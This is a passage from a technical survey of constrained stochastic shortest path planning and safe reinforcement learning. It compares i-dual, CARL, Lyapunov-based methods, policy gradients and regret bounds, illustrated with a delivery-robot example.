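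They therefore propose an estimate that requires no model. The learning system records the highest and lowest values it has predicted for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. This amounts to setting $C = 1$, which they justify for deterministic environments where a safe goal is reachable. In random environments, they expect the penalty to grow as the system keeps entering unsafe states and its predictions worsen.

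For the delivery robot, this growth would stop too early if the predictions were accurate. With a penalty of 10, even "always careful", the slower of the two simple policies, has a value of only about $-10$. The recorded difference therefore can't rise above about 10, a tenth of what the robot needs. "Always fast" would remain optimal, with a failure probability of 9.1%. Inaccurate predictions during learning could push the penalty higher, but the designer can't rely on this.

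Choosing a huge penalty to be safe can also slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties made learning take longer in a grid world where the robot had to avoid lava and a quarter of the moves were replaced by random ones.

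## Planning when the model is too large to solve whole

A linear program needs one equation for every working state, but planners rarely have a list of states. They describe a problem by its variables, such as a robot's position, its remaining charge and whether each door is open, and each combination of values is a state. Ten variables with ten values each give $10^{10}$ states, too many to list. Planning algorithms therefore build only part of the model, and several still find the exact optimum.

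### The problem as planners state it

In automated planning, a CSSP has finitely many states and actions, one starting state and a set of goals. The primary cost of every action is positive, and each secondary cost is at least zero and has a budget. Schmalz and Trevizan also assume the usual shortest-path conditions: a proper policy exists from every state, and every improper policy has an infinite primary cost. (The delivery robot fits this definition if both of its endings count as goals and the failure budget limits how often it reaches the wrong one.)

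Problems with dead ends violate the first assumption, so planners usually let the decision-maker give up at a fixed penalty. *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2016) sets this penalty to 1,000 for every cost, including the constrained ones, which also limits how often episodes can end in a dead end. For example, with a fuel budget of 10 units, at most 1% of episodes could do so.

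The linear program has to include every state that any policy can reach from the start, even if the optimal policy visits very few of them. In one test problem from the paper that introduced the i-dual algorithm, the task is to rearrange five blocks that may explode and destroy whatever lies beneath them. The full program covered about 343,000 states, while i-dual found an optimal policy after looking at about 3,500.

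### Growing a partial linear program

The i-dual algorithm starts from a model that contains only the starting state and adds states as needed. For each cost, it uses an admissible heuristic, which is a quick estimate of the cost remaining from a given state that never overestimates it.

1. Treat every state whose actions are not yet in the model as a temporary goal. Reaching it ends the episode and incurs the lower bound for each cost.
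2. Solve the linear program for this partial model, with all the budgets.
3. If the solution reaches any temporary goals, add their actions and the states to which these lead, and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, stop and read off the policy.

Constraints can force a planner to examine routes that look slow. Suppose the robot stands at a junction. The lower bound is 4 steps for the northern road and 20 for the southern one, and the lower bound on failure is zero for both. The first solution sends every episode north, so i-dual adds the northern road to the model and finds that it takes 5 steps and fails in 8% of episodes. With a failure budget of 5%, the next solution can send only 62.5% of episodes north. The rest must go south, so i-dual has to explore the southern road too. Without the budget, it would have stopped after the northern road.

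The temporary goals never make a plan look more costly than it is, so no policy for the full model can cost less than the optimum of the partial one. Once the solution to the partial model reaches only real goals, it has the same cost in the full model and is therefore optimal there.

If the estimate of the primary cost is sometimes too high, i-dual still returns a policy within the budgets, but the policy may not be optimal. Overestimating a constrained cost is worse, because i-dual may then reject policies that satisfy the budget and find no solution.

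Trevizan and colleagues compared i-dual with the full linear program, allowing each 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. In one set of problems, a vehicle has to find a survivor on a grid and bring her to safety as fast as possible with limited fuel. On a 4×4 grid where half the squares might hold other survivors, i-dual took 0.1 seconds and the full program took 598 seconds when the known survivor was one square away. When she was four squares away, i-dual took 220 seconds and the full program took 623.

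I-dual solved the problem with five blocks in 10 seconds, while the full program took 849. Trevizan and colleagues report a speed-up of two orders of magnitude for a second block problem as well, but their measurements don't support this. On that problem, i-dual averaged 865 seconds and the full program averaged 1,603, although the full program finished only 14 of 30 runs.

In a building with one elevator, the full program was faster than i-dual with admissible heuristics. These problems had fewer than 40,000 reachable states, so leaving states out saved little. I-dual also had to solve a new linear program in every round and calculate lower bounds for every new state, which took 95% of the time in some runs. A heuristic that may overestimate but gives better guidance let i-dual solve some problems with three elevators, which neither the full program nor the admissible versions could do.

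### Lower bounds that use the probabilities

Planners traditionally obtain a lower bound by assuming that the decision-maker can choose each action's outcome, which ignores how likely each outcome is. For the robot, this gives 1 step, because "fast" can reach the goal at once, while the true minimum is 1.82. For the failure probability, it gives 0.1% instead of 0.99%.

Trevizan, Thiébaux and Haslum (2017), in *Occupation Measure Heuristics for Probabilistic Planning*, keep the probabilities and simplify the states instead. They set up a small flow problem for each variable, which tracks only the value of that variable. Write $x_v(z,a)$ for the expected number of times that action $a$ is used while variable $v$ has the value $z$. The flow problems for two variables $v$ and $w$ must then agree on how often each action occurs:

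$$\sum_{z} x_v(z,a) = \sum_{z'} x_w(z',a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

With ten variables of ten values each, the flow problems track 100 values in total instead of $10^{10}$ states. An action can occur at different times in different flow problems, so the solution may not correspond to any real policy. But every real policy satisfies the constraints, so the minimum cost is still a valid lower bound.

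ROC, a version that needs less computation, counts only how often each outcome of each action occurs and keeps the outcomes in the right proportions. For every 50 fast steps that end in a delivery, for example, another 45 must leave the robot in the working state.

Because these bounds are linear programs, a planner can add the budgets to them as constraints. The estimate then rises if the lowest-cost way to continue would exceed a budget. The i²-dual algorithm puts the constraints for the bounds into the same program that i-dual solves in each round, so solving it updates both the policy and the estimates that guide the search.

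### Searching for the multipliers

CARL, the algorithm that Schmalz and Trevizan introduced in 2025, replaces the growing linear program with a series of ordinary shortest path problems. It fixes a multiplier $\lambda_k$ for each constrained cost and calculates

$$L(\lambda) = \min_\pi \left[ C_0(\pi) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(C_k(\pi) - d_k\big) \right].$$

The terms $\lambda_k d_k$ are the same for every policy, so the best policy minimises a single combined cost. Fast algorithms exist for this problem.

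$L(\lambda)$ is a lower bound on the constrained optimum for any choice of multipliers, as in the dual of the linear program. CARL looks for the multipliers that maximize this bound, and the maximum equals the constrained optimum.

For the robot, each simple policy gives a straight line:

$$L(\lambda) = \min\{1.82 + 0.0409\lambda,\; 9.90 - 0.0401\lambda\}.$$

The first line, for "always fast", rises because that policy exceeds the budget by 4.09 percentage points. The line for "always careful" falls because that policy leaves 4.01 points unused. CARL gets these slopes without extra computation because it keeps a separate running total for each cost while it solves the combined problem.

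The search starts with two multipliers, for example 0 and 1,000. At 0 the best policy is "always fast", and at 1,000 it is "always careful". The two policies' lines cross at $\lambda = 99.8$, so CARL tries this value next. It finds no better policy there, which proves that the maximum is $L = 5.9$, the same as the optimum of the linear program.

With more policies, the crossing may not be the maximum. Suppose the robot also has an action "steady", which reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and fails with probability 0.01 per step. "Always steady" takes 3.23 steps on average and fails in 3.23% of episodes, so its line is $3.23 - 0.0177\lambda$. At $\lambda = 99.8$ this line is at 1.46, below 5.9. CARL then replaces the line for "always careful" with this one, which crosses the line for "always fast" at $\lambda = 24$. No policy has a lower line at that point, so the new optimum is 2.8 steps.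 The whole search requires solving four shortest path problems.

Successive problems differ only in their multipliers, so CARL starts each one from the previous solution. Some of the old values may be too high for the new multipliers. CARL corrects them with CG-iLAO*, an algorithm for stochastic shortest path problems without constraints. *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2024) introduced the algorithm, which leaves actions out until they might improve the policy. CG-iLAO* considered 43–65% of the actions that its predecessor iLAO* did and was up to three times as fast.

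CARL also needs a lower bound on the combined cost. Adding up separate lower bounds for each cost gives a valid but often weak bound. For the robot, the lowest possible duration is 1.82 steps and the lowest failure probability is 0.99%. At $\lambda = 99.8$ their weighted sum is 2.8, while the true combined cost is 10.9, because no policy is both that fast and that safe. A bound calculated directly for the combined cost can be much tighter, but CARL has to recalculate it whenever the multipliers change. In one problem with eight blocks, this increased CARL's running time from 48 to 92 seconds.

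### Where the multiplier search can fail

With several constrained costs, CARL adjusts one multiplier at a time, which is called coordinate search. $L(\lambda)$ consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, and on such an edge every change to a single multiplier may lead downwards even though the maximum is elsewhere. Schmalz and Trevizan give an example with three routes and a budget of 1 for each of two resources:

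| Route | Primary cost | Use of first resource | Use of second resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 11 |

Only route A satisfies both budgets, and no combination with the other routes does, so the optimum is 10. The lower bound is

$$L(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = \min\{10,\; 1 + 10\lambda_1 - \lambda_2,\; 1 - \lambda_1 + 10\lambda_2\}.$$

At $\lambda = (0,0)$ this equals 1. Raising either multiplier alone to $x$ lowers it to $1 - x$, so coordinate search stops at $(0,0)$. Raising both to 1 gives the maximum of 10.

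CARL can detect the problem by comparing $L$ with the cost of the policy it extracts, because the two agree only at the right multipliers. It then switches to the subgradient method, which changes all the multipliers at once in proportion to how far the current policy is over or under each budget. In the example, a first step of size 0.01 based on route B leads to $(0.1, 0)$, since multipliers can't be negative. At that point $L$ has fallen to 0.9 and route C is best. The next step leads to $(0.09, 0.1)$, where $L$ is 1.8. The method eventually reaches the maximum but is much slower.

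Once CARL has the right multipliers, it still needs all the policies that are optimal for them, but an ordinary solver returns only one. For the robot, this would be either "always fast", which breaks the budget, or "always careful", which takes 4 steps too many. The problem can arise even when every multiplier is zero. In another of Schmalz and Trevizan's examples, a commuter can get to work equally fast by running or by taxi. Running exceeds the effort budget and the taxi exceeds the money budget, but choosing each half the time meets both budgets exactly.

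Ordinary solvers also calculate accurate values only in the states their chosen policy visits. Inaccurate values elsewhere may make an equally good action look worse, or a bad one look equally good. CARL therefore keeps every action whose combined cost is within a small tolerance of the lowest, and continues until the values are accurate in all the states these actions lead to.

The multipliers have to be precise for this to work. If the robot's multiplier were rounded from 99.8 to 100, "fast" would appear to cost 0.01 more than "careful". That difference exceeds the tolerance of 0.0001 that Schmalz and Trevizan use, so CARL would discard "fast" and be left with "always careful".

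Finally, CARL solves a linear system to find how often to use each remaining action. As in the robot's linear program, the flow equations must hold and the solution must use up every budget whose multiplier is positive. For the robot, this again gives 0.9 fast steps and 5 careful ones. The system also sets the total primary cost equal to $L$ and keeps budgets with a multiplier of zero as upper limits. Because the system contains only the tied actions, it can be far smaller than the full linear program when the problem is large.

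### How the methods compare

Schmalz and Trevizan tested CARL against i-dual and i²-dual on 43 sets of 30 problems, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each problem. Trevizan and colleagues had already used three of the five types of problem to test i-dual. In the fourth, a printer's parts can jam, and there are limits on the expected number of failures and on the use of one part. In the fifth, a driver on a journey with frequent flat tyres has to buy spares within budgets in several currencies.

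CARL solved 1,264 of the 1,290 problems, compared with 808 for the existing methods. On the sets that every method solved completely, it was ten times as fast on average as the strongest competitor. The table shows results from seven sets, where CARL uses ROC bounds and i-dual uses a version of ROC that includes the budgets. Each entry gives the number of problems solved and, in brackets, their average time.

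| Problem set | CARL | i-dual | i²-dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, largest set | 30 (127 s) | 6 (931 s) | 8 (349 s) |
| One elevator, four passengers | 22 (313 s) | 30 (340 s) | 1 (989 s) |
| Two elevators, three passengers | 28 (569 s) | 5 (1,609 s) | 0 |
| Eight exploding blocks, hardest set | 30 (300 s) | 0 | 0 |
| Printer, at most 0.2 failures | 30 (601 s) | 0 | 30 (65 s) |
| Printer, at most 0.6 failures | 30 (318 s) | 0 | 0 |
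| Flat tyres, largest set | 30 (18 s) | 30 (225 s) | 30 (1,239 s) |

All 26 problems that CARL failed to solve with ROC bounds involve elevators. Each passenger has one limit on waiting time and another on travel time, so a problem with four passengers has eight limits. In some problems with one elevator, coordinate search stalled and the subgradient method ran out of time. In others, the shortest path problems themselves were too hard.

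In the printer results, a lower bound that includes the budgets helps when the limit on failures is strict, because i²-dual can then rule out most of the model early. It is nine times as fast as CARL in that case. With a looser limit, the bound rules out much less, and i²-dual solves nothing within the time allowed. The elevator results also differ from the original evaluation of i²-dual, in which Trevizan and colleagues found that it solved more problems than i-dual, ran faster and examined fewer states.

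Many of the test problems were easy for a multiplier search. CARL needed to solve only 6.7 shortest path problems on average and never more than 30. The average number of positive multipliers was 0.62, so at least 38% of the solved problems had none, and CARL's starting guess of zero was already correct for them. Schmalz and Trevizan took the problems from earlier work and didn't choose them to suit CARL. They acknowledge that coordinate search may scale badly with many constraints. A designer with one or two budgets has good reason to try CARL first, while i-dual or i²-dual may be better for many budgets or very strict ones.

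### Deterministic policies and shared budgets

When the policy must be deterministic, the best multipliers no longer give the answer directly. One approach lists deterministic policies in order of their combined cost at those multipliers and keeps the policy with the lowest primary cost among those found so far that are within the budget. It stops when no later policy can do better. It is an anytime method, so it can return its best policy so far whenever time runs out.

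The list can be long. In the earlier example with three districts, the best deterministic policy takes the shortcuts in B and C and saves 5.8 steps. At the multiplier in that example, 1.2 steps per percentage point of failure, six of the eight policies look better than this one, so the search has to go through all six before it finds the optimum.

As another approach, Trevizan and colleagues suggest making i-dual solve a mixed-integer program in each round. Schmalz and Trevizan have since extended heuristic search from randomised to deterministic policies, which they see a practical need for in aviation and multi-agent systems.

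A large task may also consist of smaller ones that share a budget. Hong and Williams (2022), in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation*, consider a robot that must leave a burning building with six rooms. A high-level plan chooses which doors and hallways to use, and a separate plan controls the movements within each room. The expected damage from fire over the whole route must stay within a limit. Since each door is locked with probability 0.1, a detour may be needed in only 10% of episodes. Allowing 5 units of damage on that detour uses 0.5 units of the overall budget.

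The best way to divide the budget depends on how much time each room's plan saves per unit of damage, which is unknown in advance. Hong and Williams therefore search over ranges of possible budgets:

- For a lower bound on the total time, they let each room's plan spend up to the top of its range but count only the bottom of the range against the overall budget.
- For an upper bound, they use the actual time and damage of the policies they have found.
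- They repeatedly split the range with the smallest lower bound, until the two bounds are close enough.

This search is guaranteed to converge if the planner solves every subproblem for the lower bounds exactly and considers only deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many. Hong and Williams solved the subproblems only approximately in their experiments to save time, so the guarantee didn't apply.

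The experiments tested seven damage limits in a building with 18,644 states and compared the method with a mixed-integer program for the whole building. In 20% of that program's running time, the method always found a policy that satisfied the limit and took at most 1.74% longer than the optimum. In half the running time, the gap was at most 1.19%.

These gaps look small, but a larger budget also saves little time in this building. Raising the damage limit from 0.01 to 5 shortens the optimal evacuation from 145.7 to 143.5 time units. With a limit of 5, the method's policy took about 145.2, so it missed about three quarters of the possible saving. More varied buildings would better test how well the method divides a budget.

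### Approximation with a guarantee

Khonji's approximation scheme gives a stronger guarantee for deterministic policies but places more requirements on the model. It finds a policy that stays within the budget and achieves at least $1 - \varepsilon$ times the best possible value, where the value might be the area a drone surveys. The scheme first rounds values down to multiples of a small unit. It then works backwards from the last step to build a table of the lowest constrained cost at which a policy can achieve each rounded value from each state.

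The method requires a fixed maximum number of steps and non-negative values and costs. At any time, only a small, fixed number of states can lead to the same later states. If two states share a successor, the plan from one may require a high value there and the plan from the other a low constrained cost, but a deterministic policy can choose only one action there. Khonji plans for small groups of such states together. Robot navigation on an open grid doesn't meet this condition, because the robot can reach the same square from many directions and the groups become very large.

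Even when the conditions hold, achieving the guarantee can take a lot of computation. In the simplest version, no two states share a successor and each action has at most $m$ possible outcomes. For $h$ steps, the table has up to about $h^2(\ln h + 1)/\varepsilon$ values per state, and the algorithm tries every combination of values for the possible next states. With 20 steps and a permitted error of 10%, this is up to about 16,000 values per state. If each action has two outcomes, the running time is at most about $4 \times 10^{12}$ operations per state-action pair. Khonji's more general version avoids trying every combination by treating the choice as a knapsack problem with rounded values.

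## Learning a policy from sampled episodes

The linear program and the search methods need the transition probabilities, which a learning system doesn't have at the start. It picks an action, observes the cost and the next state, and repeats this over many episodes. The delivery robot would have to learn by driving that a fast step fails with probability 0.05, and about one in twenty of the fast steps it tried would damage it.

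If the system learns in a simulator, it is enough for the final policy to keep within the budget, but if it learns on a real robot, every policy it uses during learning should do so too. Early methods aimed mainly at the final policy, while much of the later theory concerns the policies used during learning.

### Raising the weight on value until the budget binds

In Q-learning, a standard method, the system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as it can. After each step it moves the estimate towards what it has just observed. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm of 2005 adds a second estimate, $R(s,a)$, for the probability that the episode ends in failure. If the system receives a reward $r$ and a failure charge $\bar c$ and arrives in $s'$, it updates both:

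$$\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*)\,], \\
R(s,a) &\leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,R(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,\bar c + R(s',a^*)\,].
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and $a^*$ is the action that maximizes $\xi Q - R$ in $s'$. This is the weighted criterion $\xi V - \rho$ from the discussion of discounted risk. Both updates use the same $a^*$ because both estimates describe the same policy.

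The algorithm raises the weight $\xi$ from 0 in small steps until the risk exceeds the limit. After each step, it learns again, starting from the old estimates. If the risk of the first policy, which is the lowest possible, exceeds the limit, no policy can meet it. Keeping $R$ separate lets the algorithm compare the risk with the limit directly, which a single combined estimate wouldn't allow.

For the delivery robot, no weight gives a policy between the two simple ones, so the algorithm returns "always careful" and leaves most of the budget unused.

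The first stage can also go wrong if the robot can wait. At $\xi = 0$ time has no weight, so waiting forever has zero risk and zero weighted cost and looks optimal. Geibel and Wysotzki's convergence proof excludes this case by assuming the usual shortest-path conditions. Waiting at a cost of 1 per step satisfies these conditions for any positive $\xi$ but not for $\xi = 0$, so starting from a small positive weight would be safer.

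*RECREG* (2026) learns a safe policy from samples and uses it to check other actions. For each action, it estimates the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps if the safe policy takes over afterwards. The proof that the safe policy converges to one with the lowest risk requires the same "proper stochastic shortest path condition". Under a further assumption, the check extends to an unlimited number of steps.

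### The grid and the feed tank

In Geibel and Wysotzki's 6×6 grid, where entering a goal earns 1, the lowest-risk policy had an average value of 0.442, only 4% below the highest-value policy's 0.46. Every policy exceeded the risk limit in the 11 error cells, because their risk is 1 by definition. In the working cells, the lowest-risk policy and the algorithm's final policy met the limit everywhere, while the highest-value policy exceeded it in two cells next to error cells.

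The feed tank is a harder test. At each of 16 steps, the controller chooses one of 21 outflow rates, trying to stay close to 0.8. The tank level must remain between 0.25 and 0.75. The inflow is random, with an average that starts at 1.8, falls to 0.2 and then rises to 1.2. If the controller held the outflow at 0.8, the average level would reach 0.74 after four steps, so a slightly above-average inflow would push the level above the limit.

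Li and colleagues solved this problem in 2002 by numerical optimisation, using a known linear model and normally distributed inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki trained two kinds of controller, ten times each, and tested each trained controller on 1,000 episodes. The table shows the average squared deviation from the target outflow, where lower is better.

| Controller | Risk limit 20% | Risk limit 10% |
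|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The reacting controller did best, but it had more information. The two controllers with fixed outflows are a fairer comparison. Of these, the learned one did 15% better than the other at the looser limit and 29% worse at the tighter one.

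Learning has the advantage of not needing a linear model or normal distributions. In a fuller version of the task, the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within limits, and their distribution had two peaks. The algorithm still found a range of trade-offs, but the lowest risk it reached was 6.2%, so a 5% budget would have had no solution. Geibel and Wysotzki expected this risk to fall if the controller had more information, such as the inflow rates.

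These controllers used neural networks instead of tables, so convergence was no longer certain. The risk also didn't rise smoothly with the weight $\xi$. Taking the policy with the best value among all the weights that met the risk limit worked better than choosing the largest of those weights.

### Spending a safe policy's unused budget

Later methods often adjusted the weight on risk continuously during learning, raising it when a policy exceeded the budget and lowering it otherwise. In 2018, Chow and colleagues objected that such a method reaches a safe policy only in the limit, so the policies it uses during training may be unsafe. They proposed starting from a baseline policy that already meets the budget and allowing only changes that keep it safe.

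Their method uses a Lyapunov function $L$, which here sets an upper limit on the constrained cost still to come from each state. It is never negative, it is zero in end states, and at the start it is at most the budget $d$. For the baseline policy it must also satisfy

$$L(s) \ge \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[c_1(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,L(s')\Big] \quad \text{in every working state } s.$$

Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality is also safe. Applying the inequality $n$ times shows that $L$ at the start is at least the expected cost of the first $n$ steps plus the expected value of $L$ afterwards. Since $L$ is never negative, the expected total cost can't exceed the budget. A condition on the whole episode thus becomes a separate condition for each state.

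The larger $L$ is, the more freedom it leaves. Chow and colleagues enlarge it by giving every step an equal share of the budget that the baseline leaves unused:

$$\epsilon = \frac{d - C_1(\pi_B)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}[T]}.$$

Then $L(s)$ is the baseline's expected remaining cost from $s$ plus $\epsilon$ times its expected remaining number of steps. (In their model the constrained cost depends only on the state, but the argument also works for the robot's costs, which depend on the action.)

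With "always careful" as the baseline, the robot has 4.01 percentage points of failure left over 9.90 steps, so $\epsilon = 0.00405$ and $L = 0.05$ in the working state. Replacing a careful step with a fast one raises the bracket in the inequality from 0.04595 to 0.0725, an increase of 0.02655. The robot may therefore go fast with probability at most

$$\frac{0.00405}{0.02655} = 0.153,$$

which is exactly the optimal policy, found in a single update.

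With several states, equal shares can miss the optimum. In the earlier example with three districts, if the dispatch counts as one step and the choice of route as another, the safe baseline leaves 5 percentage points of the risk budget to divide between two steps. The first update therefore allows a failure probability of 2.5% in each district, and repeated updates bring this up to 5%. The resulting policy saves 6.1 steps, while the optimal policy saves 6.4 by taking more risk in A and none in C. The method can't reach the optimal policy because the budget is used up by then and it can't move risk from one district to another.

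Chow and colleagues prove that, if all estimates are exact, each update keeps the policy safe without increasing its primary cost. They prove that the method can find an optimal policy only if the baseline is close enough to it, which is hard to check without knowing the optimal policy.

Chow and colleagues also assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps $\bar T$, as in a simulator with a time-out. The robot has no such limit, but the calculation for it needs only the expected episode length. If finding that length takes too much computation, they suggest dividing by $\bar T$ instead, which is safe but slows learning. With a time-out of 200 steps, the first update would let the robot go fast with probability 0.005 instead of 0.153.

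### How the Lyapunov method performed

The experiments used a 25×25 grid in which a vehicle has to reach a destination within 200 steps. Each move costs 1, arriving earns 1,000, and 5% of moves go in a random direction. The vehicle can drive through obstacles, but it may spend an average of at most five steps on them. Chow and colleagues varied the share of the grid covered by obstacles from 0 to 50% and averaged the results over 20 trials.

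With a known model, their safe policy iteration stayed within the budget and performed well at every obstacle density. A second version, safe value iteration, also stayed within the budget, but its performance fell as obstacles became denser. The multiplier method was near-optimal in most settings but began to exceed the budget at high densities. Four methods that were more cautious stayed within the budget but hardly improved on the baseline.

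One of these cautious methods limits the expected cost of each step to $d/\bar T$. For the robot with a 200-step time-out, the limit would be 0.00025, which even a careful step exceeds. A constraint on every step can therefore rule out all policies, even when some of them stay well within the budget for the whole episode.

On a 60×60 grid, safe policy iteration took 25 minutes (60 rounds of 25 seconds each), while the linear program took more than 158 minutes. However, the linear program found the true optimum, and much of its time may be due to the solver. Trevizan and colleagues had solved the full linear program for a problem with five exploding blocks, which has almost a hundred times as many states, in less than a tenth of that time.

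For unknown models, Chow and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the primary cost, the constrained cost and the remaining number of steps. They computed the allowance $\epsilon$ from the last two estimates. They tested budgets of one and five steps on obstacles, and gave the system either its position or an image of the map. Once their algorithms had found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe. The multiplier method often earned less reward and was more likely to exceed the budget during training.

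These runs don't show that learning was safe from the beginning, because the initial policy was random and could be unsafe. The guarantee also assumes exact estimates, which neural networks don't provide.

### Policy gradients without a discount factor

Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, in the direction that improves the expected total fastest. To find this direction, they weight each state by how often the policy visits it. In discounted models the weights are

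$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s).$$

This formula fails at $\gamma = 1$, because the factor in front is zero and the sum for an absorbing state is infinite. It also becomes less useful as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Under "always fast" with $\gamma = 0.99$, the working state has a weight of only 1.8%, and the rest is on the goal and failure states, where there is nothing to decide.

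Lee and Ryu replace it with the transient visitation measure $\delta(s)$, which counts expected visits to transient states only. These numbers are always finite in a finite model. For the robot, $\delta$ is simply the expected number of steps. If the policy depends on parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the total reward from the starting distribution is

$$\nabla_\theta V = \sum_s \delta(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a).$$

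The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and finite totals under every policy. The policy must also give every action a positive probability. Lee and Ryu show that all such policies have the same transient states, so a small change to such a policy never turns a transient state into a recurrent one.

For the robot, let $q$ be the probability of going fast, $v$ the expected number of steps and $f$ the failure probability. The formula also works for costs, and gives

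$$\frac{dv}{dq} = -0.449\,v^2, \qquad \frac{df}{dq} = v\,(0.049 - 0.449 f).$$

At the optimal $q = 0.153$, the derivatives are $-15.6$ steps and 0.157. Their ratio is 99.8, the multiplier from the linear program.

In this example the ratio is the same for every $q$, which makes learning with a multiplier difficult. The gradient always moves the policy towards going fast when the multiplier is below this ratio and towards going carefully when it is above, so a method that adjusts the multiplier as it learns can oscillate between risky and cautious policies.

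Lee and Ryu's convergence results apply to problems with a single total and no constraints. Their first algorithm requires every action to have a probability of at least $\alpha$, and its distance from the best policy that meets this requirement shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates. The second, natural policy gradient, rescales each update and needs no minimum probability. With growing step sizes, its error shrinks geometrically, but choosing those step sizes requires knowledge of the model that a designer may not have.

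When the model is unknown, the analysis assumes a simulator that can start from any state and action. The number of samples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ with increasing step sizes and as $1/\varepsilon^5$ with a constant step size, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. In tests on two small grids, natural policy gradient reached the optimum, while the first algorithm stopped short of it by an amount that depended on $\alpha$.

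The theorem assumes finite totals and positive probabilities. Training language models with human feedback or automatically checked answers meets both assumptions, because the reward comes only once and the model's final layer gives every possible next token a positive probability. However, Lee and Ryu prove convergence only for policies stored as tables with separate probabilities for each state. They leave models that share parameters across states, as language models do, to future work.

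### A jump that gradients can't see

Free waiting makes the failure probability jump, just as it does the total cost. If the robot goes carefully with probability $p$ at each step and otherwise waits, its failure probability is

$$\frac{0.001p}{0.101p} = 0.99\% \quad \text{for every } p > 0,$$

because the waits only delay the outcome. At $p = 0$ the robot never leaves, and the failure probability drops to 0. The gradient is zero for every positive $p$, so it gives no hint of the jump.

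Lee and Ryu have a similar example, in which staying in a state earns 0 and leaving it with any positive probability gives a total of $-1$. Both of their algorithms had an error that didn't go away. They prove that this can't happen if all rewards are non-negative, but that result doesn't cover problems with a failure charge, which is a negative reward.

Missing the jump does no harm if the designer wants deliveries, but it matters if the failure budget is 0.5%. No stationary policy that ever moves the robot can meet this budget, but a mixture of policies can. If the robot goes carefully in half of its episodes and never sets out in the others, it fails in 0.5% of all episodes and delivers in 49.5%. Wagner and colleagues use a similar example to show that stationary policies aren't sufficient for such problems. A gradient method that searches only stationary policies would miss the solution.

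Time-outs can hide the jump. If $p = 0.001$ and the simulator stops every episode after 200 steps, only 2% of episodes reach an ending, and the measured failure probability is 0.02% instead of 0.99%. This measured probability falls smoothly towards zero as $p$ falls. A learning system could then meet its budget by postponing almost all failures until after the cut-off.

### What regret bounds establish

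The regret of a learning system is the total cost of its first $K$ episodes minus $K$ times the expected cost of the best proper policy. Suppose the robot minimises time alone and takes 2,000 steps over its first 1,000 episodes. The best proper policy would take 1,820 steps in expectation, so the regret is $2{,}000 - 1{,}820 = 180$ steps. Regret includes the costs incurred while learning, which a guarantee for the final policy leaves out.

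Earlier theory mostly assumed episodes of fixed length. Without that assumption, a bad policy may never finish, and a single endless episode makes the regret infinite. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, gave an algorithm whose regret is at most of order

$$B\,|S|\sqrt{|A|K},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the expected cost of the best policy from any state, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. They also proved that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than order $B\sqrt{|S||A|K}$. Since regret grows as $\sqrt K$, the average excess per episode falls as $1/\sqrt K$, and four times as many episodes halve it.

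The algorithm is optimistic in that it considers all models that fit the data so far and follows the policy with the lowest cost in any of them. These models always leave some chance that an action leads straight to the goal, so "wait" looks promising until the robot has tried it often. The optimistic policy may therefore be improper, and the episode might never end if the robot keeps following it. The simpler version of the algorithm chooses a new policy whenever the robot reaches a state where it has too little experience with the action it is about to take.

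Even for a model as small as the robot's, with $B = 2$, two actions and a 1% permitted chance of error, the theoretical threshold for enough experience is about 120,000 uses of each action. The constant in the formula is needed for the proof and is a poor guide to how many trials a practical system needs.

In *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2021) closed the gap between the two bounds. They divide the learning time into intervals of equal length and apply an algorithm for fixed-length episodes. If an interval ends before the goal is reached, they add a terminal cost of $8B$ and start the next interval from the same state. An interval lasts about 181 steps when there are 10,000 episodes and the best policy needs at most 2 steps on average.

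This method needs an upper bound on the best policy's expected time to the goal, although later work achieved a similar result without one. The guarantee also has a term that doesn't grow with $\sqrt K$ but contains the fifth power of this time, so it is weak for long tasks unless there are very many episodes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Linear Mixture Stochastic Shortest Path* (2024) extended the theory to models whose transition probabilities are weighted combinations of known ones.

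None of these bounds limits a second cost. A robot with low regret in this sense learns to go fast almost all the time, and then fails in 9.1% of episodes.

### Counting violations during learning

For constrained problems, a learning guarantee has to cover budget violations as well as regret. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes several ways to count violations. Cumulative violation sums the expected cost minus the budget over all episodes, so a safe episode can cancel an unsafe one. If the robot alternates between "always fast" and "always careful", it is 4.09 points over budget in one episode and 4.01 points under in the next. Each pair of episodes adds only 0.08 points to the cumulative violation, although every second episode uses a policy with nearly twice the permitted risk.

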